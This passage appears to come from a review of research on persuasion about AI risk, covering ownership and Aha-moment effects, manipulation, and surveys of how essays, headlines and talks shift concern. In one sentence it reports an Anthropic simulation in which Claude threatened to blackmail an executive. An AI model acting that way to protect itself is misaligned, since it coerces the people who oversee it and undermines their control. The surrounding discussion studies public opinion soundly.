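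Ziano and colleagues conclude that ownership effects may depend on how researchers test for them. None of their three experiments involved a belief that could turn out to be false, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about theories. The three alien experiments did involve such a belief and all found the same result, but a single team ran them.

### Assembling a message

People also tend to overvalue things they have put together themselves, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. In the original experiments, people assembled storage boxes, built Lego models or folded origami, and valued what they had made more highly than other people did. The effect shrinks if people fail to finish the object or have to take it apart.

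*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023), a dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reviews several explanations for why people value something more when they have worked for it. They may need to believe it was worth the trouble, be proud of finishing it, or feel that it has become theirs. The dissertation's meta-analysis of 45 studies found that making something raised the value people placed on it by d = 0.57, or 0.38 after correcting for studies with weak results that seem to be missing from the literature. The effect was larger in studies where making the object gave people a stronger sense of ownership.

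The effect was weakest for digital items that people assembled without choosing any part of the design (d = 0.29, and possibly zero). Putting a text together on a screen is that kind of task, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the effect for persuasion.

Pelled then ran three experiments to find out whether assembling a text makes it more persuasive. Some participants read a paragraph recommending sunscreen or flossing. Others dragged jumbled pieces of the same paragraph into order, and then a notice congratulated them. Since they didn't write any of the arguments, the task tested the effects of effort and ownership without classic self-persuasion.

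Afterwards, all participants said how much they would pay an editor to construct the paragraph and rated their support for the health advice from 1 to 7. The third experiment used only the sunscreen text, placed it on a mock health website, and included an easy puzzle and a hard one.

| Participants | Fair pay, assembled | Fair pay, read | Support, assembled | Support, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
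| 153 students | $9.49 | $7.06 | 5.88 | 6.14 |
| 95 students | $12.07 | $8.60 | 5.85 | 6.07 |
| 534 American adults | $13.21 (easy), $12.20 (hard) | $11.16 | 5.48 (easy), 5.41 (hard) | 5.50 |

People who assembled the text valued the editing more, although in the third experiment only the group with the easy puzzle clearly differed from the readers. Those who assembled it did not become more favourable to the advice. The readers supported it slightly more in all three experiments, by margins that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had assembled the text saw it as less of a threat to their freedom, as reactance theory predicts, but this effect did not appear in the other two.

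Pelled nevertheless concludes that the third experiment supports the method. People who worked harder on the text thought better of it, and those who thought better of it agreed with it more. But apart from this indirect link, more effort went with less agreement, and the two links roughly cancelled out. Pelled acknowledges that people may also have thought well of the text because they already agreed with it. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that assembling the paragraph persuaded anyone who would not have been persuaded by reading it.

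The test may have been unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one. Most participants already approved of sunscreen and flossing, so their opinions had little room to improve, and a paragraph in pieces is harder to follow than a whole one. A campaigner could give lawmakers more control by inviting them to write their own scenarios of an AI accident, but a lawmaker might be proud of his scenario and still regard it as fiction.

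### The feeling of having worked it out

Someone who discovers an idea may also have an Aha moment, a sudden feeling that everything fits, which can make an unrelated claim seem truer. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave 300 participants true and false factual statements with a key word scrambled, such as "lithium" in a sentence calling it the lightest metal. Participants rated statements, including false ones, as truer when they had unscrambled the word, even though doing so gave them no evidence for the statement. The effect was strongest when the solution came with an Aha moment (d = 0.63).

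A claim about AI risk is harder to check than a fact about lithium. It is more like the claims used in a follow-up study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". In two samples of 1,500 people, about half of each sample saw the claims intact, while the rest had to unscramble the last word. On a 12-point scale, people given these puzzles rated the truth of claims at 7.21 when they had an Aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. In the second sample, the ratings were 7.34 and 6.52. The effects were about d = 0.23 and 0.25, much smaller than in the earlier experiment.

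The researchers couldn't randomly assign Aha moments, and someone who already doubts free will may find the word "illusion" faster and enjoy finding it more. Laukkonen and colleagues found that the claims people considered truest produced Aha moments about as often as the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares claims rather than people.

Another experiment randomly varied when people solved the puzzle. Those who unscrambled the word inside the sentence rated the claims' truth at 6.94 on average. Those who unscrambled the word on its own, then waited ten seconds before seeing the complete sentence, gave an average of 5.98, and Aha moments made no difference to their ratings. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the Aha feeling has to coincide with the claim to make it seem truer. But the second group also never completed the claim themselves, which could explain part of the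 difference.

The delay came before people saw the claim, not between seeing it and rating it, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra belief wears off in ten seconds, or how long it lasts. The analysis covered only 676 of the 1,564 people recruited. The researchers excluded 329 for solving none or all of the puzzles, or for having Aha moments on none or all of them, so the result may not hold for people who rarely have Aha moments.

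The feeling is often a good guide. In these experiments, people were more likely to have the right answer to a puzzle when it came with an Aha moment. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feeling is less reliable when nobody can check the answer. The paper re-analysed diaries kept by 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, they recorded their most creative idea, said whether it had come as an Aha moment and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

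The writers at first rated their Aha ideas 1.1 points above their other ideas, but six months later the gap was only 0.3 points. The physicists' gap fell only slightly, from about 0.8 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because problems in physics usually have a definite answer, while a story can go well in many ways. But the groups differ in other ways too, and both were rating creativity rather than truth.

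Whether advanced AI will escape human control has a definite answer, as a physics problem does, but nobody can check an answer yet. Someone who suddenly thinks she sees why it might happen, or why it never could, may feel as certain as a physicist, but she has no calculation that would show her if she is wrong.

### The same help for the opposite conclusion

A listener may dismiss AI risk by saying, "We could always pull the plug." If he thought of this himself, he may feel clever for seeing what the experts missed and hold on to the idea, as the participants held on to their theory about the aliens. Feelings of ownership and insight would strengthen his dismissal as readily as they would strengthen another person's concern. Similarly, the debaters came to believe whichever side they were assigned.

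Suppose ten people discuss AI risk and reach their own conclusions. Five decide it is serious and five decide it is hype. If feeling that the conclusion is their own moves each person one point further toward it on a ten-point scale, the group's average doesn't change, but the two halves end up two points further apart, and each may be harder to persuade.

This complicates the Center for AI Safety's advice to start by asking what the other person thinks about AI. The question is polite and helps the speaker decide where to start, but it may also lead the listener to commit to a half-formed objection before hearing the argument. A listener with a firm opinion will have it whether or not anyone asks. The speaker might do better to ask what the listener is unsure about, though no experiment described here has tested this.

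People who warn about AI risk can overvalue their own ideas too. Many of them became worried through long thought, which would produce a sense of ownership and a few memorable Aha moments. Their arguments may be good, but their feeling of certainty adds little to them, and someone who reasoned their way to the opposite view may feel equally sure.

### Is it manipulation to stage a discovery?

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, may show what staged insight can do outside the laboratory. One or more anonymous people posted vague clues, and followers searched the news for patterns that fitted them. In this way, followers did much of the work of "discovering" that the president was secretly fighting a ring of cannibalistic paedophiles.

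Advertisers may use a milder version. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society about the 2020 experiment, mentions posters on buses and trains with riddles that take a moment to solve. These seem fairly harmless, partly because people know the posters are meant to sell something.

A campaigner who stages a discovery picks examples that lead the listener to his conclusion but hides his purpose. If she knew his purpose, she could be more careful with his examples or ask for others. She may also treat his agreement as independent support for her conclusion, even though he supplied the examples she based it on. This is a good reason to call the method manipulative even if everything he tells her is true.

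People are easily led to a wrong answer. In two experiments described in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, researchers got people thinking about a set of related words, then showed them anagrams that resembled another word from the set. People often had an Aha moment and gave that word, which was wrong. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, but someone who has only a false insight has no true one to compare it with.

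A listener's own judgment is one of the few checks on whether a campaigner is right about the danger. He might justify a little stage management by saying that everyone's life is at stake, but that assumes he is right. An AI company that sincerely believed its products were safe could use the same excuse to lead the listener to the opposite conclusion.

Asking questions is not manipulative in itself. The campaigner could say, "I work for a group that wants to stop companies building superintelligence, and I'd like to know where you think our argument goes wrong." The listener then knows what he wants, and she can raise an objection that he has to answer. She may still have an Aha moment. In *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity* (Dolan, 2022), Laukkonen said that in lively conversations he was only willing to consider his colleagues' views once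 they had triggered an Aha moment in him. Triggering one isn't underhand if everyone knows they are having an argument.

Declaring a purpose isn't enough if the question allows only one kind of answer. The question on the alcohol poster, for instance, doesn't invite anyone to say that they drink very little. A question about AI is open only if the listener can answer that the risk is small and the speaker will take that answer seriously. One test is whether the speaker would be willing to tell the listener his plan for the conversation before it starts. The forum writer who talks to engineers, and sometimes argues the other side, would probably pass if he also said at the start what conclusion his examples were leading to.

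Being open in this way can make persuasion harder, because people resist more when they know someone wants to persuade them, and some will answer an open question by explaining why they aren't worried. A campaigner who needs a lawmaker's signature soon may not want to take that risk, but he can still say what he believes and ask her to sign.

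## What AI risk arguments do to the people who read or hear them

Since 2016, several people have given audiences real arguments about AI risk and then asked what they thought. Most audiences became somewhat more worried, at least for a few minutes. How much of the change the arguments caused is less clear, because some of the studies had no comparison group and others relied on people already interested in the subject. None of the studies compared telling people the conclusion with letting them reach it themselves.

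### Essays on a blog in 2016

Scott Alexander ran the *AI Persuasion Experiment* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, to test whether an essay he was drafting on AI risk would persuade people better than existing essays. He invited his readers to take part, especially those who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid, and more than 3,600 did. This was six years before ChatGPT, when few people worried about AI, but his readers were unusually familiar with the debate. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% said they knew it fairly well.

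The last digit of each participant's birth date determined which of five essays they read. People don't choose their birth dates, so this works nearly as well as random assignment. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous: one from the blog Wait But Why, Alexander's own draft, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, a placebo by Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the writers' names, and 67% of participants had no idea who had written their essay.

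According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read about AI were significantly more concerned afterward than people who read the placebo, so taking a survey doesn't fully explain the rise. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect, even though Cantor said his essay was about a fifth as long as the others.

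Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, each on a ten-point scale of likelihood.

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

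Alexander found little sign that each essay raised belief mainly in the steps it emphasised, though the data were noisy. He suggested that people who became more worried overall may have raised all their answers. If so, writers can't use the table to decide which step to work on.

Belief and concern didn't always go together. A commenter who searched the data found four people who gave the highest possible rating to human-level AI arriving before 2100, being hostile and defeating humanity, but rated their concern at 1 or 2 out of 10. Some may have been joking. Others may have thought that worrying would do no good, or that capable people would solve the problem in time.

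Another commenter argued that participants could easily tell whether they had read a real AI essay or the placebo, and might have raised their answers out of politeness to a blogger they liked. Alexander had partly guarded against this by asking only half the participants for their opinions in advance, so the others had no earlier answer to adjust. Both halves gave similar results, which makes it less likely that people were adjusting a remembered answer, but they could still have given higher answers to be polite. Some placebo readers complained that they couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI risk, so not everyone had guessed the design. Repeating the experiment with a stranger running it would help show whether the effect depends on participants liking the experimenter.

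The comments also show two different ways an essay can fail. Cantor's essay raised the objection that a very intelligent AI would realise making paperclips is a silly goal, and asked readers why they thought so. One reader had never thought so, felt that he was talking down to her, and stopped reading. Another, commenting on the original invitation, found it "violently counterintuitive" that a machine could be intelligent and still care only about paperclips. Cantor could have kept the first reader by changing a sentence, but the second needed a better argument about what intelligence is. A concern score would not distinguish these two failures.

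### News reports and headlines

Most people encounter arguments about AI risk in the news rather than in long essays. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study in which Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch adults either an article or a video. The material included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, a video of Elon Musk and a 500-word explanation from Vox. After seeing it, participants raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century from 13.5% to 20.3%.

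A rise of 6.8 points is large for a few minutes of news, but the study had no comparison group because everyone saw a warning. Some of the rise could be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Videos raised awareness more than articles did, but the videos also had famous speakers, so the result doesn't show that video itself is more persuasive.

Georgiadis also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. In a comment under the summary, someone from the Observatory says that over 90% of people didn't mention AI or robots at first. After the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on what they had seen, ranked AI higher or added it to their list. People who have just read or watched something about AI will have it in mind, so these changes may reflect memory as much as belief. The study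 also counted lower rankings or estimates as "no effect", along with unchanged ones, so these percentages can't show whether the messages had a boomerang effect, making some people see AI as less of a risk.

A commenter on the same summary, who was planning a similar project, disliked measuring success by how many more people now had a new nightmare. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that people have a right to know and can handle the emotion. The person who wrote the reply had felt stress after first hearing the argument at a talk, but had never regretted hearing it. The study didn't measure distress, so both sides were relying on personal experience.

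A better test of how news affects readers came a year later in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text, while a control group saw none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

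In the first experiment, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a rise of 0.25 on the same scale. When it used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, but chance could plausibly explain that result once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. So headlines have a small effect. The comparison with a control group makes these results better evidence than the larger figure from 2023.

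The question was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader can easily believe that AI could destroy humanity but won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Their strongest result is still about capability, which is the easiest part of the argument to accept.

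### When people lowered their estimates

The clearest case of people moving away from an AI risk message comes from AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four informal polls from 2024 with about 570 Americans in total. Participants stated their p(doom), read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and stated their p(doom) again.

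In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points.

Some of this movement was noise. Some participants answered with a slider, and people who don't remember their first answer will seldom pick the same number twice. Slider estimates moved more in both directions than typed ones did. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and left a comment that is hard to connect with either answer. In the main poll, roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 14,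 so even the direction of the small average gain is uncertain.

Noise is a poor explanation for the first poll, though. It should raise people's answers as often as it lowers them, so a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in only about one in 80 polls.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates. Anchoring, the tendency to move towards a number one has just seen, may explain why. As a reader of the post pointed out, the text gave 5% as an example of the substantial chance that experts assign to human extinction. Participants' average p(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%, so most of them were already above the experts' figure. Someone who had guessed 20% might sensibly lower their estimate after reading it.

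If so, the argument failed because people believed it. The result is no reason for campaigners to stop mentioning experts. When Leticia García Martínez hands a parliamentarian a list of famous signatories, it contains no percentage that could lower anyone's estimate. But a campaigner who plans to quote a figure should first find out whether the audience's own estimate is higher.

Participants also gave lower starting estimates when they chose between buttons showing ranges, such as "less than 1%" and "1–5%". Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that these buttons made a very low answer seem more acceptable. P(doom) figures from different surveys are therefore hard to compare.

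The best explanation for the first poll's result is that it listed counterarguments under each argument. When AI Impacts removed them, risk estimates went up overall. Someone who reads a case for AI risk followed by several unanswered objections has some reason to become less worried. However, the polls used different people and the first was small, so randomly assigning the two versions within one large survey would be a better test. A reader also proposed a third version, with a reply after each objection, to show whether people respond to the objections themselves or just to the fact that some exist.

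Reactance remains possible, but these results give little support for it. The argument should have put the same pressure on people with or without a list of objections after it. If that pressure had caused the fall, removing the objections shouldn't have reversed it.

### Compelling is not the same as convincing

One of the eleven texts was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. It was the third worst at raising p(doom), ahead of two real arguments.

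People may have rated the text highly because its claims about music were plausible, or because they weren't reading closely. In either case, how compelling people rate a message is weak evidence of whether it changes their minds.

Asking people how much a text has changed them is even less reliable. Wilson did this in a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family members who had tried out the survey. After reading one of four short texts, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. In the AI Impacts poll, only 20% raised their estimates, although the texts made similar arguments.

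The way Wilson asked the question probably explains most of this difference. He asked whether "this reading" had affected people's concern, and offered three answers for greater concern, one for no change and one for less. He did not measure their concern beforehand. This design was unusually prone to demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Participants who felt no different could still choose "slightly more concerned" because they had just read about a catastrophe and the researcher evidently cared about it.

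This problem affects comparisons between Wilson's four texts less, since everyone answered the same question. On his scale from −1 to 3, a story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.88, followed by the text on expert opinion at 1.52. An analogy about superintelligence scored 1.36, and an explanation of how AI systems could pursue literal goals scored 1.24. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the expert argument did not come last here, where people weren't asked for a number that an expert's estimate could pull down.

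### Three articles full of warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared ways of describing AI. Its participants were Americans without a background in computer science, who each read seven or eight pages. By 2026 most people had used a chatbot and had some opinion of AI. To check that one reading session could change anyone's opinion at all, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to read about catastrophe.

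These participants read excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its own system, Claude, threatened to blackmail an executive. After each article, they answered three questions about what it said. The analysis included the 97 people who got at least seven of the nine questions right, so it is fairly certain that they had read the material.

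Afterwards, participants in Hou and colleagues' study had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The results on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had stayed the same. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is overwhelming evidence of a change. The Bayes factor for safety testing was about 37, which is strong evidence. Bayes factors measure how certain a change is, not how big it was.

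The results favoured no change in other opinions, namely how much responsibility people assigned to AI's users and developers and whether they thought AI would replace human workers. This is some evidence that participants weren't simply giving the gloomiest answer available. But participants could more easily guess what a researcher wants from a question about whether AI is good for society than from one about who is to blame when a chatbot gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong.

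The result on loss of control, the subject closest to AI risk, was inconclusive. One reason may be that participants responded to different statements before and after reading. Beforehand, they said whether they agreed that AI can influence people's opinions, that humans may rely on it too much, and that advanced systems may become harder to override. The later statements included a much stronger claim, that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Someone could therefore have become more worried about losing control and still agreed less with the second set than with the first.

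The questions about safety testing also changed, which could explain part of the apparent loss of confidence. For example, an earlier question was about whether testing can stop hackers, and a later one was about whether it can prevent unexpected outcomes. The other groups answered the same two sets of questions, so comparing the groups' changes would help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the reading. However, the main analysis compares the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. The result on AI's effect on society is the most trustworthy because that question was identical both times.

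Even that result doesn't show that people had come to fear extinction. The report on Hinton also covers his worry that AI will flood the internet with false information, and a reader could think worse of AI for that reason alone.

### Does humanlike wording matter?

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI instead of warnings. Half of these texts were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and half were about recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each came in two versions. The texts about language models stated that nobody fully understands either how they "think and make the decisions they do" or "the mechanisms behind them", depending on the version.

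Language that makes a program sound like a person made very little difference to opinions in this experiment, although critics often say it misleads the public. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, they favoured the conclusion that the versions had similar effects on 12 of the 13 measured opinions. The result for the other opinion, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive, though there was weak evidence of a difference for language models alone.

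The 97 people who read the warnings may have picked up some humanlike language. They used slightly more of it when describing a picture of a conversation with a chatbot after reading the warnings than before. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the reported Bayes factor is only about 2.7, and people described a different picture the second time.

Writers on AI risk often have to choose between saying that a system "wants" to avoid being switched off and explaining that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. These findings suggest that the choice will have little effect on a reader's general opinion of AI. They don't show whether it matters in a warning, because only the neutral texts came in two versions. The word "want" could help a newcomer follow the argument, or it could prompt the objection that machines have no desires. Hou and colleagues also say that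 small effects might build up over years of reading about AI.

### An evening at Harvard

People at a public talk can hear questions and objections as well as the speaker's argument. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Greg Kestin's questions for 35 minutes and the audience's for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to make safe than other kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better.

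Kestin and Soares report that the 89 people who answered both surveys put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event and 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%.

This audience was unusual even before Soares spoke, with an average estimate about twice the 24% that AI Impacts found among Americans in 2024 with a similar question. The Harvard question's assumption that AI companies proceed unimpeded may have contributed to the gap, and its answer options may have too. Only one of the seven options was below 5%, while four were at 40% or above, which would make high answers feel more normal if Young is right about the buttons.

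Another problem is that 40 people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second. If those who disliked the talk tended to leave before the end, the remaining answers would make the audience look more favourable than it was. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. An independent team would be better placed to test whether his talk works, though his involvement is no reason to doubt the numbers.

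Yet objections did not reverse the effect here, though they seem to have done so in the first AI Impacts poll, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. Answering an objection can even strengthen a case, because listeners who had already thought of it no longer have that reason to doubt. This is a guess, since nobody randomly assigned people to hear the objections with or without the answers, and people who choose to attend a talk differ from people who take paid surveys.

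### Newcomers and people who have heard it before

The Harvard results varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
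| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An argument would plausibly have a larger effect on someone who hasn't heard it. The apparent reversal among experts is based on just two people, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge is weak evidence. People also rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk, so those who had just learned a lot may have underestimated what they knew before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

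Before the Harvard talk, familiarity with the argument had no significant relationship with people's estimates. This is surprising, because if the argument raises newcomers' estimates by 12 points and the change lasts, people who have heard it many times should arrive with higher estimates. Perhaps hearing it earlier had raised the estimates of people who knew the argument well, but the effect had faded or they had since heard good replies. Newcomers who choose to attend such a talk may also be unusually worried to begin with.

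The results were slightly different among Alexander's readers. Those with only a little familiarity with the topic became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for participants as a whole, but he considered the gap too small to mean much. Overall, participants who knew more tended to be more concerned (r = 0.47). But they were reading a blog whose writer took AI risk seriously, and people who are worried about something also tend to read more about it.

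Professionals may be even harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. He randomly assigned each person one of four readings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, an older essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

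The results showed a slight trend towards more concern, but it was too weak to distinguish from no effect. Only 87 people, around 22 for each text, continued past the reading to the final part of the survey, so the study could easily have missed a modest change. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and some of them already worked in AI safety.

Field suggests that people may have been defensive, but some of their written comments point to ordinary counterarguing instead. One person objected to extending a trend on a graph into the future, and another complained that the reading had no evidence, only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Such comments could come from defensiveness or from noticing a real gap in the argument.

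He also found that experts who knew less of the vocabulary of AI safety were less concerned, and he infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. He reports a fairly weak correlation (0.23) between knowing the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. Causation could also run the other way, since an engineer who thinks the subject is nonsense has little reason to learn its terms. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, we might expect a good introduction to change some opinions clearly, though a reading of under five minutes is hardly a fair test.

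### How long the change lasts

Almost all of these studies questioned people immediately after they finished reading or listening. The exception is Alexander's, which invited participants back a month later. Their concern had initially risen by about 0.5 points and had since fallen by about 0.2, leaving about two thirds of the gain. All four groups that had read about AI were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. Readers of Cantor's essay had lost more of their gain than the other groups, which Alexander attributed to noise.

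Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 2,347 took the second. A commenter wondered whether the 1,280 who dropped out had found the subject unpleasant and didn't want to think about it again. If unconvinced people were more likely to drop out, the average among those who stayed would be too high. But this could explain the difference between the people who read about AI and those who read the placebo only if it happened more in the AI group. One person who dropped out said he didn't read the blog regularly and hadn't seen the second survey in time.

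Two thirds is a lot compared with findings on other subjects. After the British conversations about politics, less than half of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that when researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, about 14% of the AI systems' original effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In one of those experiments, professional canvassers and an AI system had asked people to donate to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

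Alexander's participants may have stayed concerned because they had read a long essay and could connect later news to it. They were also regular readers of a blog that discussed AI, so many of them probably came across the subject again during the month. The placebo group read the same blog, but a post about AI might mean more to someone who has just read the full argument. Someone who sees five headlines in a survey and then sees nothing more about AI may forget them within days.

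It is also unclear whether a lasting change in concern leads people to act. Someone who moves from 5 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale and stays there for a month has measurably changed their mind, but is unlikely to write to a politician. But Alexander also mentions readers whose concern rose by three points or more. A campaigner would want to know whether those readers were still worried a year later, and whether any of them had acted.

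## Does the choice of harm or image change the response?

A campaigner who wants people to worry about AI can talk about extinction, lost jobs or a child's attachment to a chatbot, and can use a statistic, a story or a film scene. When Americans have to choose between short messages, they prefer ones about jobs and children to ones about extinction. This preference doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to persuade, and research on fear suggests that mentioning death puts people off less than some campaigners think.

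### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with familiar harms. To test this idea, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

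Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly picked messages, and the participant chose the most and least compelling, so each person saw a given message about three times, usually alongside different ones. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They preferred forced choices to ratings because some people rate everything highly.

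The simplest way to score such answers is to count how often people chose a message as most compelling, subtract how often they chose it as least compelling, and divide the result by how often they saw it. Suppose ten people each see the same four invented messages once.

| Invented message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take your job | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| AI could harm your child | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
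| AI could help terrorists build a weapon | 1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| AI could cause human extinction | 1 | 6 | −0.5 |

These scores add up to zero because every question has one winning message and one losing message. A negative score means only that a message lost more often than it won. The extinction message might leave all ten people ready to sign a petition and still score −0.5 if they liked the other messages more.

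In the real test, the jobs theme had the highest average score, and the children theme also scored well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the lowest or second-lowest theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The three messages about children did about equally well, but a single line lowered the average for mental health. In it, someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme averaged about zero. Since one sentence can change a theme's average this much, three better sentences about extinction might have scored higher. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the tactic, such as stating a risk, citing a consensus or telling a story, but they could test only a few of the possible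 wordings.

Responses differed between some groups. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, while weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. The sample was about a thousand people, so each group was small and some of these differences may be due to chance.

Because the test is a forced choice, it can't show whether even the winning messages persuaded people. A message can seem compelling without changing minds, as the text about music did in the AI Impacts poll. In a survey on AI regulation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people which of two proposals they preferred and then how strongly they supported or opposed each one. Adding a similar second question to a message test could show whether the message that came last failed or just worked less well than the others.

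Choosing a message also doesn't mean someone will act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt that jobs, the winning theme, would lead to political action. Participants cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore lead more people to retrain than to contact their representative.

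It is also uncertain whether Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people preferred these themes because they could relate them to their own lives. People without children ranked the messages about children second. A survey by Clearer Thinking found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves. When asked about their own lives, 36% expressed low concern and 35% high concern. People can evidently worry about a danger that they don't expect to affect them personally, so messages about extinction might still work.

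### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings distract from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords has also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

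Hoes and Gilardi designed their three headline experiments to test this claim. Besides the existential-risk and control groups, one group read five headlines about present harms and another read five about AI's benefits. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in the June experiment rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, they should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

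| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
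| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | No (p = 0.051) |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce three or four apparent effects even if the headlines did nothing.

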